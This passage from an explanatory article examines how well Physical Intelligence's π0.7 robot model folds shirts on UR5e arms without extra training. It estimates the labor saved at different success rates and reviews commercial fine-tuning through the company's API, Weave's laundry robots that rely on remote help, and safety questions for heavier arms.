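A robot could close part of the gap by retrying failed folds, without getting better at folding. Gobano says its robot can recognise a mistake and correct it without human help. If a robot with an 80% success rate could do this reliably, and each new attempt had the same chance, it would succeed on 96% of shirts within two attempts and 99.2% within three, with an average of 1.25 attempts per shirt. But the robot would have to notice a bad fold and spread the shirt out again, and the UR5e test measured neither skill. If the fabric caused the first failure, another attempt is also more likely to fail.

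### Counting the labor

Whether 80% is useful depends on what a failure costs and on how much help the robot needs before it starts. Take a robot that folds 30 shirts an hour. Suppose a person folds a shirt by hand in 30 seconds, needs a full minute to deal with a failed one, and needs 15 seconds to lay one flat for the robot. The person's work for 30 shirts would then be:

- folding everything by hand: 15 minutes
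- robot at 80%, taking shirts from a basket: 6 minutes
- robot at 80%, with shirts laid flat: 13.5 minutes
- robot at 99.5%, with shirts laid flat: about 7.7 minutes

With these invented but reasonable times, a robot that succeeds 80% of the time and needs flat shirts saves almost no labor. If it could take shirts from a basket itself, it would save more than a nearly perfect robot that needs them flat. Teaching the UR5e pair to untangle laundry could therefore be worth as much to a customer as raising its success rate. Ai and colleagues did not test whether π0.7's ability to fold from a basket also transfers to the UR5e pair.

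### How companies adapt the models now

Commercial users fine-tune a model, training it further on recordings from their own robot and task, rather than relying on zero-shot transfer. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) introduces the Pi API beta, a test version of the company's online service that has let outside developers fine-tune models since 13 October 2026. The customer uploads demonstrations, starts the training on the company's computers, and runs the resulting model over the internet. The customer can then use the robot's failures to decide which demonstrations to collect next.

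One early user, Almond, builds a two-armed robot called Axol. After four days of this cycle, Axol could smooth the rough edges of spacers used in its own assembly. Another company, Actor, uses the models to control an unoccupied wheel loader as it fills a dump truck. The announcement includes neither success rates nor the number of demonstrations needed for either task.

Running a model over the internet adds delay, and Physical Intelligence acknowledges that some users had connection problems. The UR5e pair can tolerate more delay because it receives commands at a slower rate. Even with π0.7's slowest prediction, the UR5e pair would have 473 milliseconds left for the network connection before the total delay exceeded what the model was trained to handle, compared with 113 on the light robot. The company doesn't name the model in the API, so these figures may not apply to it.

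### Weave's laundry robots

The best-documented commercial folding with Physical Intelligence's models is by Weave Robotics, a San Francisco start-up. *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) includes Weave's account of folding customers' clothes in a laundromat with a fine-tuned version of π0.6. When a fold goes wrong, Weave's remote staff correct it.

Weave compared two versions of π0.6, both fine-tuned for its work. For one of them, the earlier, general training had also included Weave's recordings. That version needed 50% fewer interventions per load and had 42% fewer sequences of repeated missed grasps. Recordings of the target task on the target robot evidently still helped a model that already had plenty of folding data from elsewhere, which is a reason to expect that demonstrations from the UR5e pair would also improve π0.7's folding on those arms.

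Weave's first home model, the stationary Isaac 0, went on sale in February 2026 for about $8,000. It has two six-jointed arms and can fold T-shirts, hoodies, pants, towels and underwear, according to Electronics360 (2026). Jungco (2026) reports in *Weave's $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* that folding takes 30 to 90 minutes, the software improves through weekly updates, and remote specialists help when the robot gets stuck. New Atlas objected that Weave's marketing was hard to tell apart from marketing for a fully autonomous product.

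Isaac 1, the successor to Weave's Isaac 0, has wheels and also makes beds and tidies rooms. PYMNTS's *Weave's $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026) reports that Weave opened preorders in July at $7,999, or $449 a month. Isaac 1 folds shirts and shorts by itself, but a person has to control the arms remotely for pants and other complicated items, according to IT之家's *家用机器人Isaac 1发布* (2026). The longer list of garments for Isaac 0 is therefore weak evidence of how many a Weave robot can fold alone. It isn't clear whether Isaac 1 uses Physical Intelligence's models, though Physical Intelligence still listed Weave as a partner in October.

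Remote help makes an imperfect robot usable sooner and produces corrections for later training. Ultra, which packs online orders with π0.6, reports 96.4% autonomy over a full shift. If that figure is a share of working time, an eight-hour shift includes about 17 minutes of human control. The 96.4% can't be compared directly with π0.7's 80%, because a robot may need help several times on one item, or only for a few seconds.

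### Where transfer would save work

Zero-shot transfer would mainly shorten the start of the cycle of recording, training and testing. A company with a pair of UR5e arms could test folding on the first day and record demonstrations only for the folds the network got wrong. For example, if 60 of 300 test folds failed, an operator might correct those 60 instead of demonstrating all 300. This would save the most work for a business that needs many skills on the same robot, since it would avoid a new round of demonstrations for each skill.

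Nobody has published how many UR5e folding demonstrations π0.7 would need to reach 95% or 99% success, so it is unknown how many its existing folding ability would save. It might save hundreds, or very few if a model without that ability learns the basic fold quickly and both then spend most of their training on the same rare failures. Getting from 80% to 99% means removing 19 of every 20 failures, and the remaining ones are likely to involve unusual garments or positions.

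The UR5e test used only flat T-shirts, so much of the later work would go into handling the variety of clothes found in homes. Sunday Robotics tested its own folding robot on inside-out pants, 8XL shirts, baby clothes, and clothes that someone knocked to the floor partway through a fold, according to humanoid.guide. The UR5e may also need to fold faster.

Safety becomes a bigger concern when a skill moves to a heavier arm, because a heavier arm hits harder at the same speed. The UR5e has built-in limits that stop it when it meets unexpected resistance, and these don't depend on the network. But a factory would still have to assess the whole installation, including the grippers and whatever they hold. The interviewee in Scientific American learned during a visit that the company's robots rely entirely on vision, without force sensing. A network of this kind may not detect that the arm is pressing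 too hard until something visibly moves. This matters much more when a strong arm is working next to a person than when a light arm is handling a T-shirt.

### Who can run π0.7

Developers can download the older models π0 and π0.5. Physical Intelligence expects most users of the π0 release to fine-tune it with small to medium amounts of data from their own robots. The company hasn't announced a downloadable version of π0.7. It offers its latest models through an API, which has a waitlist. It doesn't say which model the API uses, so customers could be using π0.7 or something newer.

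Repeating the 80% result would also require the image generator, which runs on four H100 processors. The generator is busy for only 1.25 seconds in every 5.25 when the instruction stays the same, so one generator could serve about four robots if their requests were well spaced. The API announcement does not mention generated images.

Physical Intelligence says its newest API model needs less data for fine-tuning, but it has not published a test of whether that model transfers skills between robots better than π0.7. Google DeepMind's latest on-device model also needs examples from a new robot to adapt to that robot.
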